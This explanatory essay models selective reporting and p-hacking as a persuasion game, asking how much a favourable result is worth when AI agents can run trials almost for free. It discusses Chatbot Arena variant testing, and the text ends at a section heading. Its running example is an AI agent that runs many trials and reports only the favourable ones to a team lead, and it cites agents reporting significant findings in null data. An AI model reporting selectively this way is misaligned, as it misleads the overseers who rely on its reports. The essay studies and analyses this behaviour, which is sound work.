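# Selective reporting when AI agents can run experiments at almost no cost

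## The sender, the receiver and the cost of one more trial

Selective reporting means publishing some of the true results of an investigation and leaving out others, usually the ones that would weaken the case. A drug company can run five honest trials and publish two of them, and an economist can fit a regression thirty ways and print the version that came out significant. Medicine has registers and reporting laws against the practice, but they work only in part. Of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors owed results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, only about 41% met the one-year deadline, according to a count cited in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026). In psychology, a large collaboration repeated published studies in 2015. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts that 97% of the original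 studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. Selective reporting was one of several suspected causes of the gap, along with small samples and a preference for novel findings.

Economists study the problem as a game of persuasion. A sender who wants a particular decision runs trials and reports on them, and a receiver reads the report and decides. In most of these models each trial costs the sender something, which limits how long the sender keeps looking for a result it likes. AI agents, programs built on large language models that write and run code with little supervision, have cut the cost of many kinds of trial to cents. It has therefore become more important to know what a favourable report is worth when the sender could have run almost as many trials as it liked, a question that the usual assumption of costly trials kept in the background.

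### The game

Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) give a simple form of the game in *Strategic Private Experimentation*. Neither the sender nor the receiver knows the state, which is whether the sender's claim is true or false. The receiver must accept or reject the claim, and she wants to accept it only if it is true. The sender wants acceptance in either case and gains U, its stakes, if the receiver accepts. Before the receiver decides, the sender can run trials one after another at a cost of c each. A trial comes out favourable or unfavourable, and favourable results are more likely when the claim is true. After each result, the sender revises its view of the claim and chooses whether to run another trial. When it stops, it writes a report, which is all the receiver sees.

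The sender can leave any result out of the report, but it cannot alter or invent results. It also cannot prove that it ran no other trials, so a report of three good results looks the same whether the sender ran three trials or three hundred. Felgenhauer and Schulte define a trial broadly, including running a regression, drawing a random sample and constructing a theoretical model.

The ban on forgery is an idealisation. Dai and colleagues defend it by arguing that falsification is less common than hiding or delaying results and usually brings harsher penalties. The ban also suits computational work, because the receiver can catch a misstated number by rerunning the code, but she can't discover the runs that the agent left out that way. Vaccaro makes the same point about open-source code, which lets others reproduce the final path through an experiment but doesn't show them the abandoned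 paths.

All this describes private experimentation. Under what Felgenhauer (2017) calls public experimentation in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, the receiver sees every outcome. Dai and colleagues study a mixture of the two, in which the sender commits to one public experiment and may then run more in private, up to a maximum that only the sender knows, called its search capacity. They compare what the sender gets with its commitment payoff, which is what it would get if it could bind itself to running a single experiment and disclosing the outcome fully.

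It also matters when the sender decides how much to search. In Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), the sender chooses its research effort once, at the outset. The receiver can then work out how many results there must be and treat any missing result as bad, so the sender discloses everything. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's game, the sender decides after each result whether to continue. The receiver can work out the sender's plan but not how many trials it ran, so Henry's argument does not apply.

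### What one result is worth

Suppose an AI agent tests a change to how a team trains a language model and reports to the team lead, the receiver, on whether the change helps. Her prior, the probability she gives the claim before seeing any evidence, is 0.2, because about one proposal in five helps. She adopts a change only if her posterior, the probability after the evidence, is at least 0.8. One trial has a 0.05 chance of a favourable result when the change does not help (its false-positive rate) and a 0.8 chance when it does (its power).

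Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of this result if it is false)

A prior of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A favourable result multiplies them by 0.8/0.05 = 16. The posterior odds are 4, which is a probability of 0.8, exactly what the team lead requires. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 proposals, 20 help and 80 do not. One trial of each yields 16 favourable results from the first group and 4 from the second, so 16 of the 20 favourable results are right.

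An unfavourable result multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If the agent runs two independent trials and gets one result of each kind, the odds come to 0.84 and the probability to 0.46, and the team lead should say no. If the agent reports only the favourable result, every statement in its report is true, but she will say yes if she takes it at face value.

The notation comes from Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, which studies a closely related game. The sender is a researcher and the receiver is a journal editor, who gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses ℓ from publishing a false one. Her best threshold is ℓ/(1+ℓ), so a threshold of 0.8 fits a receiver who loses four times as much from a wrong acceptance as she gains from a right one. Sekeres works with the logarithm of the odds so that results add up. Here a favourable result adds 2.77 and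 an unfavourable one subtracts 1.56. The distance from the prior to the threshold is also 2.77, so one favourable result is enough. A team lead who insisted on 0.95 would need two. The receiver's standard of evidence is the number of favourable results she demands.

These calculations assume a naive receiver, who treats the disclosed results as if they were all the results. A rational receiver considers how likely this kind of sender was to produce such a report, and arrives at the selection-corrected posterior. Both receivers reach the same posterior when the sender discloses every result.

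Whether the sender searches depends on the ratio c/U. The first trial in the example comes out favourable with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. If one favourable result wins acceptance, that trial is worth running whenever c/U is below 0.2. This reasoning applies to an AI agent even if it doesn't want anything in the human sense. U can stand for a reward in its training or the weight of an instruction to find an improvement, and c for the tokens, computing and time the next run uses.

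### Four kinds of trial

A trial can be any of four things, and they have not become cheap to the same degree.

| Trial | What the agent does in the example | What stays expensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | Scores the old and new models on fresh test questions | Data from human subjects, physical measurements |
| Seed | Repeats the training with different random numbers | The computing for the run, above all at frontier scale |
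| Analysis | Recomputes the comparison from the same logs with another metric or exclusion rule | Checking that the code is right |
| New experiment | Tries the change on another dataset or model size | Whatever people, instruments or training runs the new design needs |

The effort needed to run an analysis has fallen the most. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) describe how this works in *Inference After Coding Agents*. A researcher puts the data in a folder and states the question and perhaps the design. The agent then inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary estimates, revises them and settles on one to report. They say analyses that used to take weeks now take minutes. When they asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in data with no real effects, the agents reported a significant one 54% to 98% of the time. Agents are competent at the work. In *AI Coding Agents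 Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) the original data and code of published studies, and both reproduced a large share of the findings.

In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found that agent runs cost 3.4 times as much as chatbot runs, and that each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model. The agent eliminated nearly all the failures in which a script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of those in which the script runs and returns a wrong value. Someone still has to look for the remaining wrong values, and the cost of that work has not fallen to cents.

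Only some samples have become cheap and quick to collect. A simulated participant, meaning a language model that answers as if it were a person in a study, costs almost nothing. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and his co-authors on experiments that take "$1 and 30 seconds". Human participants still have to be recruited and paid, and an ethics board has to approve the study. A physical measurement still takes as long as the instrument or cell culture requires, regardless of who wrote the protocol.

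The compute needed for another seed or a new experiment depends on what has to be run. Asking a finished model the same question under another seed takes very little. Retraining the model under another seed occupies the same chips for the same number of hours as before, even though an agent can write the launch script in a minute. With a small model, the agent in the example might manage dozens of repeats. At frontier scale, the team may be able to run the comparison only once. A sender under those conditions would do most of its searching among analyses and small-scale stand-ins, where another try takes little compute, and would have the least room to choose in the one large run.

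The four kinds also differ in how much information a further trial adds. Sekeres assumes that results are independent given whether the claim is true, and calls this assumption "intentionally strong". Fresh samples nearly satisfy it, but twenty analyses of one set of logs do not, because they all share the same chance variation in the logs. An honest investigator therefore learns less from a twentieth analysis than from a twentieth sample, and a selective one gets less than a full new chance of a false positive.

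### Cost and flexibility together

Cheap trials do harm only if the experimenter has something to vary. Vaccaro compares three ways of doing research by the marginal cost of another configuration and the number of defensible choices open to the researcher. Behavioural experiments on people leave many choices open, but the expense of each new attempt limits repetition. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard metric leave fewer choices. Experiments that use AI agents as subjects are both cheap and flexible. Another configuration takes "seconds and pennies", and the experimenter can vary the model, the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the rule for retrying a failed answer and the definition of the outcome.

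The comparison is qualitative, but Vaccaro also ran a simulation that gives an idea of how much a researcher's choices can change the result. It tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher free to pick a combination could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could have supported the claim of human-like anchoring with agreement across three model families.

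The training example is somewhere between the benchmark and the agent experiment. If the team lead has named the test set, the metric and the checkpoint in advance, the agent can vary little besides the seeds. If she has asked only whether the change helps, the agent can also search across test sets, metrics and checkpoints for a favorable result.

### How many researchers work this way

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 4% in education. Doctoral students and postdocs were more than twice as likely to use one as tenured professors. Among agent users, 97% had AI write code for quantitative analysis, the kind of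 trial that has become easiest to run.

Anthropic sells the most popular of these tools and recruited respondents by offering access to it, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. But the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed people who use agents through a desktop application. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) counted on a different basis and found a far lower share, about 2.1% in February 2026 among scientists of all fields with a GitHub profile linked to their researcher ID. It projected roughly 10% by the end of the year. Spending has risen fast since then. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures of $34 billion a year for AI coding applications by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025, though that covers commercial software as well as research. None of these figures measures the number of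 analyses behind each published result, which the game depends on.

### What can grow as the cost falls

When c falls, the number of trials, the inflation of the reported result and the error in the receiver's belief can all grow, but they need not grow together. Inflation is the gap between the reported figure and the average that fresh trials of the same kind would give. The error in the receiver's belief is the gap between the probability she gives the claim and the selection-corrected posterior. If an agent recomputes one comparison two hundred ways and the answers barely differ, the best of them is hardly inflated. Ten training runs with different seeds may differ a good deal, and the best of them can then overstate the gain by a wide margin.

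Even a badly inflated figure doesn't have to mislead anyone. If a team lead knows that a reported 0.8 is the best of ten runs, she can correct for that and reach an accurate belief well below 0.8. If she thinks it came from a single run, she will believe 0.8 and be wrong. She can also be too skeptical. If the agent ran one trial and reported it honestly, but she suspects it ran a hundred more, she will reject a change even though 0.8 was justified.

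## How far selection goes as trials become cheaper

With a naive receiver, the sender keeps searching until another trial isn't worth running, and that point depends on what the receiver rewards. If a team lead asks only for a favourable result, the agent can stop at the first one. If she gives more credit for a larger gain, the agent has some reason to keep searching, however good its best result already is.

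### When one favourable result is enough

Suppose the change to the training method does not help. Each trial still has a 0.05 chance of a favourable result. The chance that n independent trials all come out unfavourable is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This comes to 23% for five trials, 40% for ten, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. It passes 50% at the fourteenth trial.

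After each failure, the agent tries again if the next trial's chance of success is greater than c/U. In the example this chance starts at 0.2. Each failure makes it less likely that the change helps, so the chance of success drops to 0.088 after one failure, 0.058 after two and 0.052 after three. It never drops below 0.05, because even a useless change passes one trial in twenty. An agent with c/U at 0.1 therefore stops after one failure, an agent at 0.055 stops after three, and an agent below 0.05 continues until a trial succeeds.

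Once the cost is that low, reducing it further doesn't change the search, because the agent stops at its first favourable result. That takes 1.25 trials on average if the change helps and 20 if it does not. All 100 proposals in the earlier example already come back with a favourable result, and the team lead adopts them all, believing that 80% of them help when only 20% do. With a limit of five trials per proposal, she would have adopted 20 useful changes and about 18 useless ones.

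### When a larger number is worth more

Now suppose each trial produces a number, such as the measured gain on a benchmark, that equals the true effect plus normally distributed noise. All quantities are in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical distance between a trial's result and the true effect. Assume the sender knows the true effect and gains one unit for every standard error it adds to the reported number. The cost per trial, c, is in the same units. If an extra standard error is worth $100 to the sender, c = 0.01 means each trial costs $1.

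Call the noise in the next trial Z, and suppose that the best result so far lies z above the truth. The next trial improves on it only if Z is larger than z, and then by Z − z. The expected improvement is E[max(Z − z, 0)], which shrinks as z rises. The sender should continue while the expected improvement exceeds c, so it stops at the first result that reaches the z solving

E[max(Z − z, 0)] = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)) = c

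Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that the noise falls below z. The threshold stays the same however many trials have failed, because the next one always has the same cost and the same odds. A trial clears the threshold with probability 1 − Φ(z), so the mean number of trials is 1/(1 − Φ(z)). The mean inflation is the average of Z among values above the threshold, which is φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

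| Cost per trial (c) | Stopping threshold (z) | Mean number of trials | Mean inflation | Mean total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 38 | 2.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | 304 | 3.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 3.36 | about 2,600 | 3.62 | 0.26 |

All columns except the number of trials are in standard errors. Each tenfold cut in the cost per trial multiplies the number of trials by between seven and nine, so the sender's total cost falls. Each cut adds less than one standard error to the inflation, and less than the previous cut did. The sender's profit, which is the inflation minus the total cost, equals the threshold z in every row.

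Inflation grows slowly because large values of normal noise are extremely rare. The height of the normal curve falls as e^(−z²/2), so the threshold z grows roughly like √(2 ln(1/c)) as the cost c falls. This formula describes the growth rate but is a poor substitute for the table. At c = 0.0001, it gives 4.3, while the exact threshold is 3.36. A sender holding out for five standard errors would need a cost below one nineteen-millionth and would run about 3.5 million trials.

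At c = 0.001, a change with no effect has an average reported gain of 3.02 standard errors. A single, honestly reported trial would show a gain that large about 1 time in 800. This is already more than enough to mislead a naive receiver, though a rational one would discount the number heavily.

The slow growth also depends on the noise being normally distributed. A search through thousands of runs will sooner or later hit a coding error that produces an absurdly large gain, and a sender looking for the maximum will pick that run. Galiani and colleagues found silent errors in agents' scripts, so this risk is not just theoretical.

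Both kinds of search occur in ordinary research. P-hacking means steering an analysis towards a small p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the true effect were zero. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) describes two ways of doing this. In the threshold approach, a researcher stops as soon as the p-value falls below a target such as 0.05. In the minimum approach, the researcher computes a whole set of p-values and reports the smallest. The threshold approach leaves a break in the distribution of published p-values at the target. The minimum approach usually just shifts the distribution towards smaller values, and statistical tests for p-hacking have much more trouble detecting it. A receiver who rewards size as well as significance therefore gets more inflated results, with fewer signs of inflation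 in the published record.

### What limits selection when trials are free

Under the stopping rule, the threshold goes to infinity as the cost per trial, c, goes to zero. This assumes an endless supply of independent trials, which the sender rarely has.

Often only a limited number of analyses are defensible. If K of them are free, the sender runs them all and reports the best result. With independent noise, the best of ten lies 1.54 standard errors above the truth on average, the best of twenty 1.87 and the best of a hundred 2.51. A sender with only twenty analyses, all free, therefore inflates its result less than one that pays 0.01 a trial and can keep running trials indefinitely.

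Analyses of the same data are also correlated. In a regression example from Elliott and colleagues, a researcher estimates the effect of one variable and can include either of two control variables. Each control has a correlation of γ with the variable of interest, and the two controls have a correlation of γ² with each other. The two test statistics then have a correlation of 1 − γ². If γ is 0.3, this correlation is 0.91, so switching controls barely changes the answer. The correlation falls to 0.5 only when γ reaches about 0.71.

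If twenty analyses have a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, half of the variance in each result comes from chance features of the dataset that affect all twenty alike. The sender can select only on the other half, so the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), falling from 1.87 standard errors for independent analyses to 1.32. When the true effect is zero, the chance that at least one of the twenty passes a one-sided 5% test falls from 64% to 34%, about the same as for eight independent trials. At a correlation of 0.9, the expected inflation is only 0.59 standard errors.

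Elliott and colleagues point out that a researcher who searches across control variables can improve a p-value but cannot reach any value they like. The data and the problem determine the joint distribution from which the available p-values are drawn.

#### A bound for reused data

An agent seldom works through a fixed list. It looks at the first result, decides what to try next, and may end with an analysis that nobody would have thought of at the start. The field of adaptive data analysis studies what this does to the answers when all of them come from one dataset. Its simplest bound is

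expected inflation ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

where σ is the standard error of each analysis and K is the number of different analyses that the search could have ended on. The noise must be normal or have tails at least as thin, but the analyses can have any correlation and the sender can try them in any order.

The proof only needs to bound M, the expected value of the largest noise among the K analyses, because the noise in the reported result cannot exceed that largest noise. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the expected value of e^(t × the largest noise), which is at most the sum of the K separate expected values, or K·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2 ln K)/σ minimizes the right-hand side and gives M ≤ σ√(2 ln K).

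For twenty analyses the bound is 2.4 standard errors, and for a thousand it is 3.7. But K counts every analysis the agent could have reached, including those it never ran. An agent that makes twenty yes-or-no choices in response to the data could end up at any of about a million analyses, so the bound rises to 5.3 standard errors even if it ran only twenty regressions. The true inflation may be far smaller. A tighter bound replaces ln K with the mutual information between the results and the choice of analysis, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the data. If the agent fixed the analysis before seeing any data, both the mutual information and the bias are zero.

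However, the bound covers only noise. Analyses can also differ because they measure different things, and then the standard error doesn't limit how far the sender can move the answer by choosing among them. In Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, for example, more data would not have reconciled the conflicting answers.

#### Seeds and fresh samples

When an agent repeats a training run with different seeds and reports the best score, the gain from luck depends on the spread between seeds, which can be small. If scores on a benchmark vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of twenty runs gains about 0.6 points from luck, and the best of a thousand gains about 1.0. The choice of seed therefore cannot explain a reported improvement of three points. But the team lead needs to know the spread to make this argument, and she cannot work it out from a report of a single run.

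Requiring fresh data from people or instruments limits the search more simply, by keeping c high. At c = 0.1, the sender runs five or six trials and inflates the result by about 1.4 standard errors. This protection is weaker when the sender can choose the sample size. With 1,000 participants, the sender can run one large study or ten studies of 100. Each small study has a standard error about 3.2 times that of the large one, so the best of the ten overstates the effect by 1.54 × 3.2, or nearly five of the large study's standard errors. The receiver therefore also has to require a minimum sample size.

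### When each further trial costs more than the last

The stopping rule above keeps the cost of a trial constant. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) let it rise. Their researcher starts with one estimate and can pay for independent new ones, which they call fast p-hacking because the p-value can change a lot each time. He can then pay to adjust his best estimate, or its standard error, until the result is significant. They call this slow p-hacking, and it represents the many small choices in handling messy data that each move the p-value a little. A journal publishes every significant result and a fraction 1/δ of the others, so a higher δ means a more selective journal. Publication is worth V to the researcher.

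The first case is a researcher who can only redraw. He believes the true effect is zero, so at the usual 5% level a new draw has a 0.05 chance of turning an insignificant result into a significant one. That chance is worth 0.05 × (1 − 1/δ) × V to him. If every draw cost the same, and less than this amount, he would continue until he succeeded, just like the agent with c/U below 0.05. Cai and colleagues assume instead that the cost of the nth draw rises without limit, so there is a last draw worth making, n*. For example, if δ = 10 and the nth draw costs n thousandths of V, the researcher gives up after 44 draws. If an agent cuts all the costs to a tenth, he gives up after 449.

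When the researcher can also use slow p-hacking to make an estimate significant, he keeps drawing until his best estimate passes a threshold. This threshold starts close to significance and falls as draws become more expensive. He stops in any case after the last draw he can afford. Once he stops, he p-hacks his best estimate to significance if it lies above a lower, fixed threshold, and otherwise reports it as it is. The stopping threshold would have no reason to fall if the cost per draw were constant and the number of draws unlimited.

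So rising costs keep the number of draws finite, but this result depends on the assumption that costs do rise. Cai and colleagues justify it by the scarcity of experimental sites and subjects and by the damage that continued p-hacking does to a researcher's reputation. Neither reason applies well to an agent that reruns code in a private folder, where the hundredth analysis costs about as much as the first. A fixed compute budget or a deadline would also keep the number of draws finite.

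Their answer to the question in the title depends on the kind of p-hacking and on the journal. They measure bias as the distance between the average published estimate and the truth, and compare it with the bias in a world where journals select on significance but nobody p-hacks. Redrawing increases the bias whenever it occurs. Slow p-hacking, which works through small adjustments, increases the bias when journals are only mildly selective and reduces it when they are very selective. When researchers can do both, the overall effect goes in the same direction as that of slow p-hacking at these two extremes of selectivity. Banning redraws therefore never increases the bias, but banning small adjustments can increase it if journals are selective enough.

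A small calculation shows how p-hacking can reduce the bias of published estimates. Suppose the true effect is zero and a journal publishes only estimates above 1.645 standard errors, the one-sided 5% line. Without p-hacking, 5% of studies are published, and their average estimate is 2.06. Now suppose every researcher with an estimate between 1 and 1.645 pushes it to the line. The published average falls to 1.78 because the added studies all have the smallest publishable estimate. But 16% of studies are now published, and all of them are false positives. Cai and colleagues say that their result concerns only the bias of published estimates, not false positives or the loss of trust.

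They also fit the model to two literatures. For behavioural nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, they estimate that an insignificant or negative result was 8% as likely to be published as a positive significant one. The average published effect was 0.53 on a standardised scale, against an estimated true mean of 0.17. They estimate that selective publication alone would have produced an average of 0.96, so p-hacking appears to have removed 54% of the bias. For the effect of development aid on growth, they estimate that p-hacking instead added 27% to the bias. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The estimates assume that true effects follow a normal distribution, and the main version lets each researcher draw only one extra estimate, though they report that the findings are not sensitive to this limit.

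Cheap reanalysis can still do harm, even though it is mostly of the slow kind. The bias falls in this model because researchers stop once they reach the threshold. An agent told to find the largest effect would not stop there, so its search would look more like the best-of-K calculation.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

AI developers have been able to select in this way on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site uses a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to estimate each model's strength from these votes, and publishes the result as a score. Developers can enter unreleased models under invented names, see their scores privately and choose which version to release.

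In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count such entries. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles on the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. Including the separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

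Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more scores is higher on average than a single score whenever the scores vary, which is the finite-menu result again. The size of the effect is disputed. In the simulation in the paper's main text, testing 20 private variants raises the top score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper still puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants. Singh and colleagues also entered the same model on the live leaderboard twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

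LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers chose, so the 100-point figure is not evidence about the real site. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The response also notes that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. A companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the bias grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate.

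For two evenly matched models, a score based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is 6.3 points and the best of 50 identical entries should gain about 14, so the operators' figure of 11 is about right. With only 1,000 votes each, the standard error is 11 points and the best of 27 would gain about 22. A gain of that size matters in a crowded ranking, where 17 points were enough to separate the two copies by four places. The 17-point gap is unremarkable, since it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 15.

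Reaching 50 points with 20 variants would require a spread in scores of about 27 points. Noise alone doesn't produce that much at these vote counts, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. Such differences probably exist. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had been candidates for release, and they scored 1097 and 1059, a gap more than twice its standard error.

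*Feedback on Figure 7* treats this part of the gain as legitimate, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That is a reasonable defence for someone choosing a model to use, provided the developer releases the version that earned the score. Fresh votes would confirm that version's advantage, so by definition its score is not inflated. The defence is less convincing for someone comparing developers. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a family of models with a lower average score beats a stronger family because the weaker family's developer tests several variants and the other developer submits only one. A variant that wins votes on the site may also be no better at anything else.

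Fresh votes deal with the noise if the site collects them after the developer has chosen a model. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. If 3,000 old votes from the selection stage stay in the average and count equally with 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the bias remains, or about 7 of the 11 points. Dropping the old votes would remove the bias completely.

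The rules have become somewhat stricter since then. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, applies the preliminary label to any model that was tested anonymously before release, until it has received enough fresh votes, though it doesn't specify how many. If a model appears on the site before its general release, its provider must also confirm in writing that it intends to release the version tested. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a public limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and permanent publication of every score. The policy still allows developers to test several variants, subject to the site's capacity, and withdraw the ones they do not want to release.

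## How a rational receiver discounts selected results

The naive team lead in the running example adopted all 80 useless changes. A rational team lead who accounts for the agent's search will still adopt some useless changes, but Bayes' rule limits how many, and the limit does not depend on what a trial costs.

### The ceiling on false acceptances

Let p be the prior and t the posterior the receiver requires. Let A be the chance that she accepts a true claim, and B the chance that she accepts a false one. Now sort all the claims that reach her by the report that comes with them. She accepts a given report only if at least a share t of the claims arriving with it are true. Pooling all the reports she accepts cannot bring that share below t, so

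pA / (pA + (1 − p)B) ≥ t

Solving for B gives

B ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/t] × A

In the example p is 0.2 and t is 0.8, so each bracket equals 0.25. The team lead accepts at most 6.25% of the useless changes, even if she accepts every useful one. Out of 100 proposals, she would then accept 20 useful changes and at most 5 useless ones. She can accept at most p/t of all claims, or 25% here, because the true claims she accepts are at most a share p of all claims and at least a share t of the claims she accepts.

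The proof doesn't depend on the number of trials or their cost, so cheaper trials cannot raise the ceiling. One honest trial per proposal is enough to reach it. She then adopts 16 useful changes and 4 of the 80 useless ones, and that 5% is exactly the ceiling of 0.0625 × 0.8.

The ceiling limits how often she is wrong to accept a change, but it doesn't guarantee that she learns anything. If trials are free and the agent shows her one favourable result per proposal, the reports for useful and useless changes are identical. Her posterior stays at 0.2 and she rejects all 100 proposals. The agent has deceived nobody, but the team loses 20 useful changes and the agent gets no acceptances.

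The proof assumes that her prior is correct. Suppose she believes that one proposed change in five is useful when the true figure is one in ten. She still demands evidence that is 16 times as likely for a useful change as for a useless one, so she accepts at most 6.25% of the useless changes. But there are 90 useless changes for every 10 useful ones, so up to 36% of the changes she adopts can be useless, rather than the 20% she thinks she is tolerating.

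She also needs a correct model of the agent's search, which means knowing how often a useful change and a useless one would each lead to the report in front of her. She doesn't have to know how many trials the agent ran on a particular proposal. If her model is wrong, even the 6.25% limit may not hold, as happens with the naive team lead.

### Three passes out of how many?

Suppose the team lead adopts any change for which the agent can show her k favourable results, or passes. The agent runs n independent trials and shows her k passes if it gets at least that many. A is then the chance that n trials of a useful change produce at least k passes, and B is the same chance for a useless change. The selection-corrected posterior is still pA/(pA + (1 − p)B).

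Sekeres proves that this posterior falls back to the prior if k stays fixed while n grows. Given enough trials, even a useless change will produce any fixed number of passes, so A and B both go to 1 and the report no longer distinguishes between the two kinds of change.

If the standard is three passes, a naive team lead multiplies her odds by 16 three times, which raises them from 0.25 to 1,024 and her posterior to 0.999. The corrected figures are lower and depend heavily on the number of trials behind the report.

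| Trials run | Chance that a useless change gets three passes | Corrected posterior after three passes | Passes needed for a posterior of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.96 | 3 |
| 20 | 7.5% | 0.77 | 4 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.22 | 10 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.20 | 62 |

With 100 trials, nine passes fall just short, at 0.7985. The number of passes she needs rises with the number of trials, but the share of trials that must pass falls from 30% at ten trials to 6.2% at a thousand, approaching the 5% that would pass by luck alone.

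The team lead can ask for much more than these minimums without rejecting useful changes, because a useful change passes 80% of its trials. Sekeres shows that if the required share of passes stays at any level between the false-positive rate and the power, the posterior goes to 1 as the number of trials grows. If the agent runs 20 trials and the team lead requires eight passes, a useless change meets that standard about three times in a million, and a useful one almost always does. The search then gives her much better evidence than a single honest trial, provided she knows the agent ran 20 trials and sets her standard accordingly.

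The collapse also requires many available trials. If only ten analyses are defensible, the posterior after three passes is still 0.96 even when the analyses are free to run.

Correlation between trials weakens the case for counting passes. If every pair of the 20 trials has a correlation of 0.5, a useless change gets four passes about 9% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the trials are independent. The posterior after four passes drops from 0.94 to 0.73. The false-positive rate of the eight-pass standard rises by a larger factor, from three in a million to nearly 3%. Sekeres suggests that the results should carry over if the editor counts only effectively independent tests, but concedes that this requires knowing the correlations.

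### Why a selected number can stay informative

Once the agent can always get a pass in a pass-or-fail trial, its reports on useful and useless changes look the same, because no result is better than a pass. A measured gain has no maximum, so a useful change will still reach higher numbers than a useless one under the same search.

The difference is large in the running example. With normal noise, a one-sided 5% test has a power of 0.8 when the true effect is 2.49 standard errors. The best of 100 trials then averages 2.51 standard errors for a useless change and 4.99 for a useful one. If the team lead sees only this best number and accepts anything above 3.75, she accepts 0.9% of useless changes and rejects about one useful change in 50,000. If she had instead been shown three passes from the same 100 trials, she would have put the probability that the change is useful at 0.22.

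She can make a similar correction when the agent follows the stopping rule for numerical results. If she knows the cost per trial, she can calculate the average inflation and subtract it. This leaves the spread of the noise above the stopping threshold, which shrinks as trials get cheaper.

| Cost per trial | Inflation to subtract | Remaining spread | Honest trials that would be as precise | Mean number of trials run |
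| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One honest trial | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.46 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.32 | 0.34 | 8 | 38 |
| 0.001 | 3.02 | 0.28 | 12 | 304 |
| 0.0001 | 3.62 | 0.25 | 17 | about 2,600 |

Costs, inflation and spread are again in standard errors, and the spread is a standard deviation. The spread shrinks because most results that clear a high threshold are only just above it. The corrected figure is therefore more precise than a single trial reported honestly, but the agent has run far more trials than that precision needs.

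The correction doesn't stop the agent from searching. If the team lead has no strong prior view about the size of the effect, she subtracts the same amount from every report, so the agent gains as much from raising its reported number as it would without the correction. At c = 0.001, an agent that ran one trial and reported it honestly would still have 3.02 standard errors subtracted for a search it never made. So the agent searches, running trials worth 0.30 standard errors on average, even though the team lead isn't misled.

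She can also misjudge the cost. If she believes it is 0.01 when it is 0.001, she subtracts 2.32 standard errors instead of 3.02 and overrates the change by 0.7. That error is more than twice the remaining spread, so she will be too confident in a wrong figure. But the error is limited because inflation grows slowly as the cost falls.

#### The tails of the noise

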